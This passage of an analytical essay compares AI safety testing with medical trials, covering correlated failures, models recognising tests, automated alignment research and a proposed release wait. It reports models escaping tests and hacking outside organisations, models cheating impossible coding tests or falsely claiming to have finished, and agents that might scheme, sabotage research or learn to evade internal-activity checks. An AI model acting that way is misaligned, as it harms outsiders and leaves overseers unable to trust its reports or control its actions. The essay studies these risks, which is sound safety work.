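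This is a large advantage, but mainly for faults that show up in an answer or a short conversation, as those in the study did. It doesn't help much with harms that develop in people over months.

### No healthy model to compare with

Jeong had no healthy model to use as a baseline for his scans, and developers can't easily supply one because people disagree about what a model should do. A tenant may want help writing a misleading letter to his landlord, the company running the chatbot may want to sell him a subscription, and the landlord would prefer the truth. By contrast, a patient with pneumonia, her doctor and her family all want her lungs to clear.

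But medicine's norms are also partly a matter of choice. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. About 46% of American adults had the condition under the new definition, compared with about 32% under the old one. One reason for the change was a trial in which more intensive treatment prevented heart trouble and deaths in people at high risk.

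Developers could likewise count a behaviour as a fault if removing it leaves people better off, without first finding a perfect model. They would still have to decide whose benefit counts, but this is easier for the worst behaviour, so it is easier to agree that a model is dangerous than that it is aligned. Almost nobody wants a model that breaks into a hospital's computers, for example, while people may argue about the tenant's letter.

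### A subject that can understand the test

Models can often recognise when they are being tested, which tuberculosis bacteria in a drug trial cannot do. A model with aims that its developer would want to remove would also have a reason to behave well until the tests were over.

Some patients gain by misleading their doctors, such as a lorry driver who hides his seizures to keep his licence. Doctors then look for evidence the patient can't easily control, such as brain-wave recordings. Developers might similarly use a model's internal activity to check whether it is misleading them. But if they also use that evidence in training, the model may learn to evade the check, whereas epilepsy doesn't adapt to brain-wave recordings.

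For now, the problem is smaller than it could become. Researchers can start every test with a fresh copy of the model that has no memory of earlier tests, which they can't do with the driver. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) also points out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models write down what they intend or do something obviously deceptive. The paper warns that methods tested on such models may not work on models more capable than people.

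### When an average hides the danger

If a drug injures one patient in 1,000, the injuries usually happen separately. Copies of a model can all fail at once. Suppose that 10 million people use a product and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm. If the harms are independent, the expected number is 10,000, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 100

The actual number will almost certainly fall between 9,500 and 10,500.

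If all the harm would instead come from one shared fault with a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody is harmed and a 0.1% chance that all 10 million people are. The average is still 10,000 injuries, but a government that prepared for that number would be preparing for an outcome that can't happen.

Williams and Scurrell think the concentration of the AI market adds to this danger, because one model's errors can reach children, working adults and the elderly at the same time.

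Averages can also make the more dangerous of two models look safer in tests. Suppose that model A gives an answer that costs someone $1 in 2% of conversations. Model B does so in only 1%, but once in 100 million conversations it causes a disaster costing $1 billion. A test of a million conversations has a 99% chance of including no disaster, in which case B will look twice as good as A. Over a billion conversations, A does $20 million of damage and B about $10 billion.

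Drug regulators have an easier task because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, their tests make it likely that harms will occur often enough for ordinary statistics to apply. A single failure in medicine can also harm many people, as when a batch of vaccine is contaminated or an infection spreads beyond a trial. But Carpenter and Ezell say that infectious disease specialists often know at least some of the warning signs.

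In this respect, bridge engineering is a better guide than medicine. An engineer designs a bridge for the heaviest load it is likely to bear, not for the average lorry. AI developers need the same caution, but they can't calculate the worst case as an engineer can. They can instead pay people to search for it, and they can avoid giving any one model control of too much at once.

### Learning from failures

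Soares objected to relying on outcome tests because the first serious failure might leave no chance to learn from it. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point by comparing alignment with physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light waves travelled through a substance called the ether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and the mistake did no damage in the meantime. But a developer that wrongly concludes a very capable model is safe may release it before anyone finds the error, and the damage could be permanent.

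If 5% of serious AI failures are catastrophes from which nobody can recover, the chance of getting through ten serious failures without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Those who got through could still underestimate the danger. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, ten failures without a catastrophe can't rule out a catastrophe rate of one in four at 95% confidence.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since developers can change the risk by how they train and test their models. He is right that they can, and understanding one failure can help them make the next less likely. But each new model may also be capable of greater damage, and lessons from a weak model may not apply to a strong one.

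### Tests that harm outsiders

In July 2026 developers got a warning of this kind from their own tests. After two of OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which a model had broken into another organisation's systems. None of the organisations had noticed, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). In August the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI disclosed more escapes (Constantin, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, 2026).

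Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. If Anthropic had checked a random sample of 10,000 runs, it would have had an 80% chance of missing all three. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

In these incidents, the models did harm partly because they mistook real systems for part of a test, whereas developers usually worry that a model will behave well because it recognises a test. Their instructions had told the models they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found no sign that they were pursuing goals of their own. The older models continued even after finding evidence that they had reached the open internet, but the newest one stopped. That is encouraging, though three incidents are far too few to establish a trend.

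Experts disagreed about how serious the OpenAI incident was. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), Nate Soares called it a "warning shot" against making models smarter. Others saw it as part of the ordinary trial and error of improving cybersecurity. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people have carried out cyberattacks as long as the internet has existed, and that models that can carry out attacks can also help defend against them.

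Most drug trials endanger mainly the people who have agreed to take part. In infection challenge studies, however, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who could infect others. According to *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*, researchers can reduce this risk to nearly zero by following strict biosafety measures and isolating volunteers while they are contagious. If they don't do this, they can monitor the surrounding area for the strain they used.

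American research rules do little to protect bystanders. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* notes that the federal regulations mention only a duty to minimise risks to research subjects. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, adds that US standards set no specific limit on risks to people outside a study and don't require their consent. A report on proposed Zika virus studies recommended allowing such risks only if researchers could reduce them to nearly zero, because bystanders generally can't know about them, avoid them or consent to them. The three organisations that Anthropic's models hacked also couldn't know about the risk, avoid it or consent to it.

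Steel thinks researchers do not need every bystander's consent. Nearly all research affects outsiders, even if it only makes parking near the hospital harder, so requiring everyone's consent would let one objector stop almost any study. People also impose small risks on each other all the time, for example by driving past pedestrians. Steel argues that in a democracy, researchers who follow the law already have the community's permission, because citizens can change the law.

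This argument is a weaker defense for AI developers. The law already forbids breaking into other people's computers, so a test that ends in a break-in has gone beyond what the community permitted. Legislators have written few rules for containing models during tests, but when a technology is this new, the lack of a rule is weak evidence that the public has accepted the risk.

A developer might reply that companies face hackers every day, so one more attack makes little difference. Medical researchers have had the same argument about places where a disease is already common. *Ethical issues surrounding controlled human infection challenge studies* quotes an African scientist who considered most of the added risks more academic than real, and a researcher from a rich country who stressed unlikely but severe outcomes. For AI tests, the second view is more persuasive, because nobody knows how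 severe the worst outcome could be.

Developers can't avoid the problem by not testing. Anthropic has said that safety tests come before release because nobody yet knows what the model can do. Without them, the public would be the first to find out. Developers could isolate the model more strictly during tests, which is easier than keeping a volunteer in a hospital ward for weeks, but this makes the test environment less like the real world and so easier to recognise as a test.

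### Which of medicine's delays apply to AI

Two centuries passed between Lind's experiment on sailors and the streptomycin trial. Alignment doesn't have that long if the forecasts of rapid progress are right. But medicine was slow for several reasons, and not all of them apply to AI:

| Cause of delay | Example in medicine | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Streptomycin patients took months to improve or relapse | Not to faults visible in a model's answers, but it does to harms that develop in people |
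| Missing statistics | Louis could not calculate how many patients he needed | Hardly, because the methods exist |
| Professional resistance | Many professors rejected Semmelweis's theory | Yes, and commercial pressure adds to it |

AI researchers can look up in minutes the kind of statistics that Louis lacked, but it is harder to predict how much they will resist evidence against their methods. A doctor who believed in bleeding could practise all his life without seeing clear evidence against it, while an AI researcher can see a favourite method fail within hours. That should make bad ideas easier to give up. However, AI companies also have investors and competitors, and a result that delays a release costs them money. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes companies as having to balance safety against pressure from investors to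 release new models.

Biology still determines how quickly harm develops in a person. Faster chips won't shorten the time it takes someone to become dependent on a chatbot or lose a skill by no longer practising it. Williams and Scurrell suspect that the danger to skills is greatest for people still learning them, but they acknowledge that researchers have not yet established this.

### Slow harms and fast releases

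If a company released a new model every four months, a trial that followed users for a year would end three models later. A trial as long as the main trial of hormone therapy, about five years, would end 15 models later. By then, the model it tested might have no users.

If a harm occurs at a steady rate, a company can make up for a shorter trial by including more people. Halving the length roughly doubles the number needed. In CAST, the trial of heart-rhythm drugs, 8.3% of patients on the drugs and 3.5% of those on placebo died in about ten months. By Lehr's rule, detecting that difference takes about 390 patients per group. If the deaths were spread evenly over time, a 90-day trial would need about 1,300 per group and a 14-day trial about 9,000. A popular chatbot has enough users for a trial of that size.

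But adding users to a test can't reveal a harm that hasn't begun. Streptomycin usually took weeks or months to produce resistant bacteria, so a two-week trial would have missed most of the later failures even with a million patients.

Researchers can partly solve this by following people instead of products. From 1951, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill followed British doctors for decades to learn how smoking affected them. Manufacturers meanwhile introduced filters and changed their brands, but the results remained useful because the newer cigarettes were similar enough to the old ones. Researchers could follow chatbot users in the same way while the models change. The results would be less useful if a new model affected people differently from the old ones, and nobody would know whether it did until some time after its release.

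### Who would check automated alignment research

If AI systems improve faster than people can study them, developers could use other AI systems to help study them. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that developers should do this, because aligning systems much more capable than people may take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce.

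Chen and colleagues compared their AI agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to propose a training method. The agents found a better method for all seven kinds of failure that the people worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

The comparison gave the agents an advantage because they could see their scores and try again, while the people could not revise their ideas. Chen and colleagues also picked the best of roughly 150 methods, so luck inflates the agents' score. They therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. It is better evidence that agents can cheaply produce many promising methods for people to refine.

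Some of the safeguards in the study resemble those of a good drug trial. Before each experiment, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and the system froze the text before any results came in. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. But these safeguards depend on a benchmark that can show whether a method worked.

Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research that has no such measure. Suppose that AI agents write ten papers on whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own aims. Someone has to judge what the papers show together, and people may be bad at this. If each result is twice as likely for a sound model as for a scheming one, and the papers are independent, the ten results shift the odds in favor of a sound model by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who started at 50% would then put the chance of scheming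 at about 0.1%.

But all ten papers might rest on one assumption about how models work. If there is still a 10% chance that this assumption is wrong and the papers therefore show nothing, the chance of scheming is about

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about 50 times as high, although no single paper contained a mistake. Doctors made a similar error when they trusted many studies of hormone therapy that shared the same confounding.

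Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model share their weights and training. Agents trained on human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers overlook. The agents will also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. If they produce thousands of papers, reviewers will have less time for each.

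Current models give some reason for concern. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples, according to their developers' figures, which Bowkis and colleagues cite.

Carlsmith is more hopeful because much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of checking. He would automate that part first and use it to develop better ways of checking the rest, such as arguments about systems that don't exist yet. This order seems right, but the plan could still fail if the AI agents were scheming, since they might sabotage the research or hold back their best work. Carlsmith also thinks that developers may not have enough time.

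Developers could at least measure how well the checking works. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team uses AI to help find them. The share they find would measure the review's sensitivity, much as testing an audit on models with implanted faults measures the audit's sensitivity.

### A wait before the next model

Amodei's proposed "speed limit" would give people more time for such checks. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could later lengthen the wait substantially, according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days, though Amodei says it may grow.

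A wait delays the next model by less than its full length, because researchers can go on using the previous model in the meantime. If that model lets them work at speed v₁ and the new one at speed v₂, a wait of W days delays the next model by

W × (1 − v₁/v₂)

The Straits Times reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose a new model raised this to three times the unaided speed. Then v₁/v₂, the ratio of the old research speed to the new one, is about 2/3, so a 14-day wait delays the next model by about five days and a 90-day wait by about 30. If the new model instead made research ten times as fast as the previous one did, the delays would be about 13 and 81 days. The rule therefore has little effect while progress is gradual and a much larger effect if progress suddenly speeds up, which is the situation the rule is meant for.

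Häggström thinks that even waits of 60 to 90 days are inadequate. He calculates that if people lose control after six more generations of models, Anthropic's 14-day waits would gain them at most 84 days. By the same reasoning, the longer waits would gain at most 360 to 540 days. He wants companies to stop, whatever their competitors do. Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because the benefits are large. If Häggström is right about the danger, a delay helps only if people use it to find a solution or to agree to stop.

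Anthropic has also found a short delay useful. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week delay to the company's next model "very substantial". In medicine, six weeks is a short follow-up, barely longer than the five weeks over which ISIS-2 counted deaths. But Amodei says the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

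In 60 to 90 days, evaluators could repeat audits, try hard to provoke dangerous behaviour, run fine-tuning experiments with several random seeds, and check a sample of the AI agents' research by hand. That is too little time to find out whether a safety measure still works after a year of attacks. Nobody knows in advance how long a particular model will take to check, so the agency's power to extend the wait may matter more than whether the initial wait is 60 or 90 days.
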